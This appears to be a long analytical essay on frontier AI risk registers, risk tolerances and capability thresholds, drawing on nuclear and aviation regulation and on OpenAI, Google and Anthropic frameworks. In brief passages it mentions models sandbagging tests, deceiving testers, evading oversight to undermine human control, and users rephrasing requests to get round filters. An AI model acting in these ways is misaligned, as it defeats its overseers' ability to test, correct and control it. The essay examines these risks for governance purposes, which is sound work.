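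AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, also matches one of the developers' usual threats, bringing the total to roughly three of the 24 areas. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two areas that, in the experts' judgement, stayed above 10% with safeguards. Developers' frameworks usually track two of those five areas.

The percentages should not go straight into the likelihood column of a register. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and who have no record of accurate forecasting. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they were asked about far larger catastrophes, those causing at least around 800 million deaths. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about the worst outcomes.

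The definition of a catastrophe is also a problem. It treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a death, while US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Financial losses therefore reach the top level much more easily than deaths do, and an expert who gave an area a 10% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of financial loss. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after finding that some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

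Readers also can't combine the experts' estimates into one overall probability, because the risks are probably correlated and the areas overlap. A biological weapon made with AI's help, for example, could belong to two areas. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the experts never gave such a figure.

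The ranking is also weaker than it looks, because the five areas in the table had nearly equal average severity scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The results still support the more modest finding that people who study AI risks see several outside the developers' usual list as comparable with the ones on it. The experts also each chose three top concerns from all 24 areas. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, then disinformation and influence, with 22.1%. OpenAI once tracked a risk closely related to disinformation and influence.

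### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, each with four levels: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. At "medium" for persuasion, a model could write something as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece. At "high", it could match someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and at "critical", it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, so a persuasion score of "high" or above could have stopped a release.

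OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three remaining categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created a second list, which left out persuasion too, for five abilities that fell short of the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, including help with nuclear weapons and deliberate underperformance in tests.

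The company's reason was that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing. He argued that a system at the old "critical" level, able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, would surely be dangerous enough to watch. He also had OpenAI's model o3 evaluate the argument, and its output favoured restoring persuasion at least to the second list. Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism of the removal, along with praise for the clearer categories.

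OpenAI still had usage policies against manipulation and still investigated misuse, but it had no published threshold for persuasion and no promised response. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. One of the four risks it covers is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. Its threshold for severity is also much lower, and covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

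The new entry, manipulation, has little detail. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and sets out tiers of capability. It has no tiers for manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area, and is still at an early stage of working out how to assess it. It also argues that monitoring after release would often work better than testing before it. On the invented developer's form, the scenario and controls would have entries, but likelihood, severity and residual risk would be blank. The older framework remains in use, so OpenAI now keeps two lists, and manipulation is on only one of them.

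### Why some risks become orphans

Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations handle new risks, calls a risk like this an orphan risk. In July 2026 he compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. The resulting paper, *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, is on the site Future of Being Human. A model from Anthropic, one of the four companies, wrote the first draft, and Maynard then rewrote it. The paper identifies four filters that a risk usually has to pass before a company includes it in the company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

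OpenAI's criteria explicitly require a risk to be measurable and severe, and persuasion does poorly on both. A tester can check whether a model gives correct instructions for making a toxin, but testing whether it could swing a national election would be impractical and unethical. The damage from a swung election is also hard to express in deaths or dollars. Persuasion is harder to audit too, because an outsider needs evidence that the company has managed the risk. A log can show that a filter blocked a request for a pathogen, but a persuasive paragraph may be an advertisement, a sermon or propaganda, depending on who uses it and why.

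The case for competitive cost as a filter rests more on inference than the case for the others, because published frameworks record what companies chose but seldom what the alternatives would have cost. Customers pay for models that write persuasively, so a strict limit on persuasion would plausibly hurt sales more than a limit on help with nerve agents.

OpenAI's reversal on manipulation helps to separate the explanations. Maynard notes that there is little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely between April 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI had not solved the measurement problem either, since it listed the risk while admitting that its approach was undeveloped. The main change was in the law. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, which shows that a developer can set a threshold for it, though Google had by then agreed to sign the EU's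 code of practice. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

Sociologists had described similar behaviour long before frontier AI. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power argued that people held responsible for failures become preoccupied with risks to their own reputation. In *A Theory of Risk Colonization* (2006), Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell distinguished societal risks from institutional risks, which threaten the organisations responsible for managing societal risks. They argued that concern with institutional risks can spread into the management of societal risks.

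A developer's register could have this problem and still look complete. A manipulated election is a societal risk, and a lawsuit about it is an institutional one. The lawsuit is much easier to record because it has a likely cost, a legal department to own it and a deadline for responding. Recording a risk that the company can measure also offers it some protection, because it can later prove that it did its job, whereas an entry for a risk it cannot measure may only prove that it knew about the risk. Power and Rothstein's group were writing about auditors, regulators and public bodies, so their work suggests a motive for developers but does not show that any developer acted on it.

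### The case for a short list

Developers have a serious argument for short lists. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for listing a risk so that the gravest risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. In its first framework, it similarly argued for a small set of categories that staff could study in depth. OpenAI conceded at the time that the list was almost certainly incomplete, and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

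The Frontier Model Forum argues that safety frameworks suit risks with four features: the model adds to the danger from existing tools, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would happen quickly or be irreversible. Harms that arrive without warning need a plan made in advance, while ordinary policies can adjust to harms that build up visibly. The Forum also notes that countries broadly agree about weapons of mass destruction, but that views of other AI risks can vary between cultures.

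This is a good argument for limiting which risks can stop a release. A company with 24 stopping rules, most tied to poor measurements, would either halt for no good reason or learn to ignore them. The argument is much weaker as a reason to leave a risk off the register. A register can hold hundreds of entries, each with an owner and a review date, and only a handful need thresholds. OpenAI's second list shows that a developer can track a risk without giving it a stopping rule, and the company has not explained why persuasion could not go on that list.

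The requirement that a harm be fast or irreversible also has little to do with how serious the harm is. A slow harm that people could in principle undo does not meet this requirement, however large it becomes.

### Risks with no single event or owner

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that slow harms could be as dangerous as sudden ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from lesser harms, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust. Together these harms weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

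A severity threshold excludes such harms one at a time. Suppose a company tracks only risks that could cost at least $200 billion, and ten different harms from AI cost $20 billion each. None would qualify, although together they cost $200 billion. Kasirzadeh is also concerned that the harms can make one another worse. People who no longer trust the news are easier to defraud, and people who have lost money to fraud may trust institutions less. A register with a separate row for each harm cannot record that connection unless someone adds a scenario that combines them.

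In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no attack or AI rebellion. As Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument, economies, states and cultures spread power among people partly because they need human labour, thought and consent. If AI can replace these, strikes, consumer choices and votes lose some of their force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people had time to notice the change, they would be losing the means to correct it as it happened, since a government that depends less on its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to listen to them.

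The invented developer could fill in only part of its form for this risk. It could describe the scenario and give the cause as millions of separate decisions to use AI in place of a person, most of them reasonable for whoever made them. But it could not name a particular model under "affected system", and it would have no event to count when estimating likelihood. The experts in the Delphi study would look first to developers of general-purpose models and to governments as owners of the risk. But a developer that kept its own model out of offices and ministries would change little if its rivals sold theirs. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards on models cannot resolve such risks, which they assign to competition policy, labour protection and other public arrangements.

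A government could still write an entry that tracks a trend instead of an event. For example, statistical agencies already publish the share of national income that goes to wages, and a finance ministry could own the entry and review it each year. The share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so the ministry would need other indicators. It would also have to decide how large a fall would require it to act.

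## How much risk is too much, and who decides?

A completed register entry shows how large a risk is, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. An organisation can make that decision in advance by setting a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that it must not exceed. The hypothetical developer that runs hacking tests, for example, expects one break-in every 50 years. If its tolerance were one break-in every 100 years, it would have to strengthen its automatic check or halve the number of tests.

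### Ways to judge a risk acceptable

Many industries also judge risks without a fixed number. Koessler and colleagues describe several ways to do this, and observe that the choice between them can reflect an ethical view that people rarely state.

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safeguards until the money, time or trouble required for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has no formula for when this point is reached, according to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), but its starting point for high risks is a factor of ten. Suppose a filter would cost an AI developer $30 million and prevent an expected $5 million of harm. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject it, but with a factor of ten the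 developer would have to install it, because only a cost above $50 million would be grossly disproportionate.

A rule that requires the best available technology is easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare safeguards without estimating probabilities. But the best available safeguards may still be poor. A combination of AI developers' leading practices would have scored only 54% in the assessment of their frameworks after Seoul.

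Regulators can also ask whether a new technology is worse than what people already live with. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative. AI developers can compare a model with search engines or, more controversially, with rivals' models. If the baseline moves with the technology, the total risk can gradually rise while every comparison looks harmless. OpenAI avoids this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help its models give beginners with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

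Others weigh the risk against the benefits. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society would justify one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured the benefit by companies' revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Google promised in 2018 to go ahead with risky applications only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague limit. Anthropic now applies a similar test in its published Risk Reports, which explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks.

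### Where the limits in nuclear power and aviation came from

In its 1986 report, the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The document distinguishes tolerating a risk, which means living with it for the sake of a benefit while expecting someone to keep reducing it, from accepting a risk, which means being content to leave it as it is. HSE therefore needed two limits, one for tolerable risk and one for acceptable risk.

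Large groups of workers in British industry rarely faced a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000, so HSE treated this as the most that a job should normally impose. It considered it unacceptable for a large plant to expose any member of the public to more than a tenth of that risk, or one in 10,000 a year, which was also about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE regarded a risk below one in a million, roughly that of being electrocuted at home, as broadly acceptable, because people do not change their behaviour to avoid it. After a second inquiry, it adopted a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations.

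The data behind these limits were records of deaths that people already put up with, and the factor of ten was a judgement. HSE had much less evidence for disasters, so it looked at two other dangers on the Thames. Engineers had calculated that the industrial plants at Canvey Island had a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, and the designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below one in 1,000. HSE inferred from these "rough comparisons" that one in 1,000 was the highest yearly chance of a major disaster that Britain would tolerate, and that people might reasonably demand a lower chance where they had a choice.

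Regulators' limits on the risk of disasters vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators considered a yearly chance of one in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators set the equivalent limit for tunnels and fixed installations at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

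The best-known figure in aviation is also one in a billion. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Such failures should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that every possible failure added up to less than this was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

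10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. The limit applies to each kind of failure rather than to the whole aircraft, and the FAA says it is not a target for the accident rate. Aircraft must also be designed so that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. The FAA does not accept a calculation of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

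AI developers could copy these numbers but not the evidence that supports them. HSE had mortality statistics, and aviation regulators had accident records and then decades of service in which to test their round-number assumptions. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, where the threat is an "intelligent adversary". Most of the threats in AI developers' frameworks also involve an intelligent adversary, and a model that deceives its testers poses much the same difficulty.

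Even in nuclear power, ONR's numerical targets are guidance for its inspectors, apart from the legal limits on radiation doses. The legal duty is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and it applies even to risks below one in a million.

### Which events count as catastrophes

The FAA's guidance classifies a failure that kills two people as catastrophic. AI companies and legislators set much higher thresholds, and these differ from one another. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, prepared for the California State Assembly, gave the figure as more than 100 deaths.

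Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a chain of hospitals, killing 80 patients and causing $3 billion in losses.

| Document | What counts | Does the hospital attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
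| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats"; no number | Almost certainly not |

Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate document, as OpenAI does in its governance framework, so neither company can ignore the hospital attack altogether. But the policies the companies designed for themselves address much larger harms. Their safeguards against larger attacks may also stop this one, but those policies don't require anyone to show that they would.

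A high floor can also exclude the greater of two risks. If criminals carried out ten such attacks every year, 800 people a year would die. An attack that killed 5,000 people once a century would kill 50 a year on average. The Preparedness Framework's definition covers only the second risk, although the first would kill 16 times as many people.

All four definitions set a minimum severity for the events a developer has to consider, but they don't limit how likely those events may be. A developer could accept a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 deaths or refuse a one-in-a-billion chance, and either choice would fit the definitions. A tolerance would also have to limit the likelihood, for example by requiring that the developer's models create no more than a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills more than 50 people.

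A risk limit means little unless the developer also states which threats and what period it covers. US regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. Similarly, an AI developer that allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from each of four threats would be accepting a total chance of about four in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit the business cycle, but a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

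### The case for and against numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues make several arguments for stating such a number. A limit on harm addresses what the public cares about, whereas a limit on a model's abilities may single out a harmless one. A limit on harm also lets a company use one unit for different dangers, so that it does not spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while tolerating a far greater risk from biological weapons. It discourages excuses once the results are in, and it leaves companies free to look for cheaper or better safeguards, because the regulator specifies the outcome and not the method.

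The main argument Koessler and colleagues give against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 and the estimates for a model run from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The model passes or fails depending on which estimate the company uses, and a company that wants to release the model will be tempted to use the lowest. They suggest having outsiders check the estimates, or asking different assessors about separate steps of an attack so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate.

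Another objection is that general-purpose AI is like electricity, whose suppliers cannot foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count. Regulators might include harm by malicious users, for example, but exclude job losses. This makes a limit workable, but it repeats the problem of the short risk register, because the excluded harms may have no limit.

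Every release already accepts some risk, and a written limit on that risk would at least give critics something to dispute. This weakens the objection that people will never agree on the value of a life or on how cautious to be.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that numerical limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They say companies should use the limits mainly to decide which abilities call for stronger safeguards. If a risk estimate exceeded a limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, before going ahead. This is a sensible way to use poor estimates, although a limit that only informs a decision is easier to override when a launch is at stake.

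In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, are more doubtful that estimates can produce a clear line. They expect estimates for rare or new catastrophes to give "a very broad plausible range", so they recommend margins of safety. In the example above, a tenfold margin would require a best estimate below one in 100,000 to satisfy a limit of one in 10,000. They also want developers to supplement the numbers with qualitative judgements of impact. They call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" because, they argue, waiting for better data means acting only after the harm. They explain how to set limits but draw no red lines of their own.

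In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 come closer to setting such limits but do not give a number. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers the "scale and probability of harm" and adds safety margins, but it does not state what probability would be too high. Anthropic calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it puts no figure on "significantly". Anthropic (2026) also says that its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but estimating risk is different from setting a limit on it.

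### When the worst outcome is extinction

Some people fear that AI could kill everyone, and the usual methods handle this possibility badly. Suppose AI carried a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. Each person's risk would be one in a million, on the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. Expected deaths would be 8,000 a year, the same as if AI killed 8,000 people in separate accidents every year. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between the two cases, although humanity could recover only from the accidents. HSE recognised that individual risk does not adequately measure the whole risk. It wanted to add up every kind of harm from a nuclear accident, but did not know how to calculate the total.

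Cost-benefit analysis also gives unstable answers. The tournament forecasts mentioned earlier put the chance that AI would kill at least about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, which amounts to between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, it would be worth spending up to $800 billion to remove the risk using the lowest forecast, and up to $28 trillion using the highest.

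The answer also depends on how much future people count. Economists often discount future costs, and at 5% a year a death in 100 years would count for less than a hundredth of a death today. HSE noted that discounting deaths in the distant future raises ethical problems. The nuclear industry's policy was instead to give people in the foreseeable future at least as much protection as people have now. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. An analyst who counts that as a loss may find that almost any chance of extinction is too high, while one who does not may find that a cure for a common disease outweighs a small chance of extinction.

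Comparing costs and benefits can still help a developer choose between two safeguards, because the assessments of both use the same uncertain figures. It is much less suited to deciding whether to run the risk. The British system has an advantage there because it weighs costs only for risks below an upper limit and treats risks above that limit as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances.

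### Who should set the limit

A company that sets its own risk limit decides how much danger other people should face, and it earns money if the limit is generous. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate body to set it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they stay within it, while AI developers mostly do both themselves.

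HSE went further and argued that Parliament and the public, rather than regulators, should make the final judgement on whether the benefits of nuclear power justify its risks. It gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live nearby while others further away share the benefits. HSE published its first set of limits for comment, published the comments, and revised the document after a public inquiry had examined it. It later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, after a consultation that drew just over 150 responses. This was limited public consent, even though many responses came from groups, but people outside the industry could see the proposed limits and object to them.

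Consultation can change which risks a limit covers as well as where the limit is set. The first draft from Raman and colleagues, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of AI. The final version also treated large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as possible intolerable risks, after workshops with people from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and after similar changes in European policy.

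Leaving the limit to regulators raises practical problems. Companies know most about what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about likely attackers, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk. A regulator would also need considerable expertise to check a company's figures. And because a model released in one country can cause deaths in another, no national parliament can speak for everyone at risk. These problems are reasons for regulators to demand information and work together across borders, but they do not make it more legitimate for a company to set the limit itself.

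Governments have been slow to decide how much AI risk is too much. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, leaves that decision to developers. It requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, does not prescribe a particular standard.

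Without an outside limit, each developer decides whether its own risk is acceptable. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date, drawing on advice from an internal safety group and, where appropriate, outside experts. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, probably through national regulation harmonised across countries. Until then, both companies rely mainly on descriptions of what a model can do to decide when it needs stronger safeguards.

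## How does a limit on risk become a threshold that triggers action?

A limit such as one catastrophe in 10,000 years gives a developer's staff little guidance when a new model finishes training, because nobody can observe the likelihood of a catastrophe. Staff therefore need a threshold, a level of something observable at which the developer has agreed to act. The threshold can be an amount of computing power used in training or a score on a test, and the action can be running more tests, adding safeguards or delaying a release.

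### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Legislators find it convenient because a developer can work out the amount before training begins and an inspector can check it against the records. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

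Compute is a crude guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of calculation, and users can give a finished model new tools. To allow for both, Anthropic planned in 2024 to run its full set of tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements made after training had built up. It intended to use the results to decide which safeguards a model needed.

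A capability threshold is a defined level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. It indicates danger more directly than compute does, and a developer can test for it. But a capable model may still pose little risk if only a few trusted people can use it.

A risk threshold is a risk tolerance used to trigger action. Because estimates of harm are still so uncertain, it is best used for now to decide where to set capability thresholds. A developer that skips this step can list worrying capabilities but cannot explain why they become worrying at one level rather than a lower one.

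### Pairing a danger signal with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues describe how a developer can turn a risk tolerance into a threshold that triggers action. The developer chooses a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works. It then sets a rule that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench needs a particular level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

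The tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguard depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. The invented cybercrime model, which brings more attacks and more successful ones, adds $560 million to victims' yearly losses. Suppose the developer will tolerate an added loss of $150 million. The safeguards must then remove at least $410 million, or about 73% of the added loss:

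1 − 150 ÷ 560 ≈ 0.73

If a stronger model let criminals succeed in 12% of their attempts instead of 8%, the 20 groups would carry out 36 successful attacks a year, and the added loss would be $1,040 million. With the same tolerance, the safeguards would have to remove 86% of that loss. The share they may let through would fall from 27% to 14%, so a 50% increase in the criminals' success rate would require safeguards about twice as tight.

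The developer can also start from its safeguards and calculate the capability threshold. If the best safeguards available removed 80% of the added loss, the developer could tolerate a model that added as much as $750 million in losses before safeguards, which puts the capability threshold at a success rate of about 9.6%. Campos and colleagues expect this order to be the usual one, since few safeguards exist against the gravest AI risks and developers can mostly vary only how capable their models are. If a model needs a stronger safeguard than the developer can build, they think the developer should pause development.

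The result is only as accurate as the estimate of added loss, and SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ on that estimate by more than a factor of ten. If the invented model's true added loss were $56 million, it would need no safeguards. If it were $5.6 billion, the safeguards would have to remove more than 97% of the loss. Campos and colleagues accept that linking test scores to harm in this way is still difficult.

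It is also hard to tell whether a safeguard achieves a 73% reduction, because nobody can count the crimes it prevented. If a filter blocked 90% of malicious requests, and each rephrased request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, a criminal who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A useful control indicator therefore has to measure how well the filter withstands repeated attempts. Campos and colleagues suggest counting the conversations each month in which users get round the safeguards. They also want a separate indicator for security, which makes sense because a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter.

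### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote down

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In the weapons category, a tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A tier 2 model can help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

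The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. It also introduces two tracked capability levels for significant but less severe harm. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's levels.

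Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks. The table divides some of the three companies' thresholds into parts with a fixed point of comparison and parts that somebody has to judge.

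| Threshold | Fixed point of comparison | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: weapons, tier 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Whether the help given to beginners is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks, tier 3 | Working attacks on unknown flaws, with no human help | Whether the model can do this in "many" well-defended critical systems |
| Google: weapons, critical level | A world without generative AI | Whether the added harm is "at severe scale" |
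| Google: AI research, acceleration level | Historical rates of progress | Whether progress is "substantially" faster |
| Anthropic: new weapons | Harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19's; AI models of 2023 | Whether the model can stand in for a world-leading specialist |
| Anthropic: automated research | Double the earlier rate of progress | Whether automation plausibly explains much of the increase |

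Anthropic's doubled rate of progress is the only numerical trigger in the table, and none of the thresholds includes a test score. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its own use, as signs that a model may have reached a new tier, but it bases the decision on "a holistic judgment". Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

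There is a reasonable case for relying on judgement instead of fixed tests. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, arguing that predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger action too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A score written into policy two years ago might be trivial for today's models to reach. But when a threshold depends on words such as "meaningful" and "substantially", two careful teams could disagree about the same results, and an outsider could not show that either was wrong.

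The companies' safeguards are no easier to check against a required strength. Google recommends a level of security against theft for each critical level, but it may wait until a model reaches that level to choose its other safeguards. OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it does not state how strong the safeguards must be. Anthropic promises filters for weapons requests at least as robust as its first ones, which sets a minimum based on past performance. None of the three frameworks derives the strength of a safeguard from a stated tolerance, which is how the 73% in the cybercrime example was set.

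The consequences are also milder than the pause Campos and colleagues want. When one of Google's models reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it outside the company. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally in the meantime.

### The threshold Anthropic reached

Anthropic has declared that it met its threshold for automated AI research, which makes this threshold the best test so far of how such a trigger works. Automated AI research is the threat that could bring forward all the others. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

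"Dramatically" here means at twice the earlier rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example of a baseline, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold improvement. Two years of that would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in one year.

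The new rate of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so it does not have to wait for it to happen.

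Since early 2026, Anthropic had struggled to determine whether its models had crossed this threshold. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. METR particularly objected to the weight Anthropic gave to a small staff survey, since people answer such questions unreliably.

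The public version of the next risk report, in August, said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR read both versions and calculated from the private one's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

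METR released the review on 5 November alongside a fuller study, for which its staff had spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data. The study's main evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but stressed how uncertain that share was.

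An estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, and its interval extends well to either side. The choice of data and method matters even more than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20% faster, the estimate would fall to about 1.6. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so few readers can settle the matter themselves.

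Five days later Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of that filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

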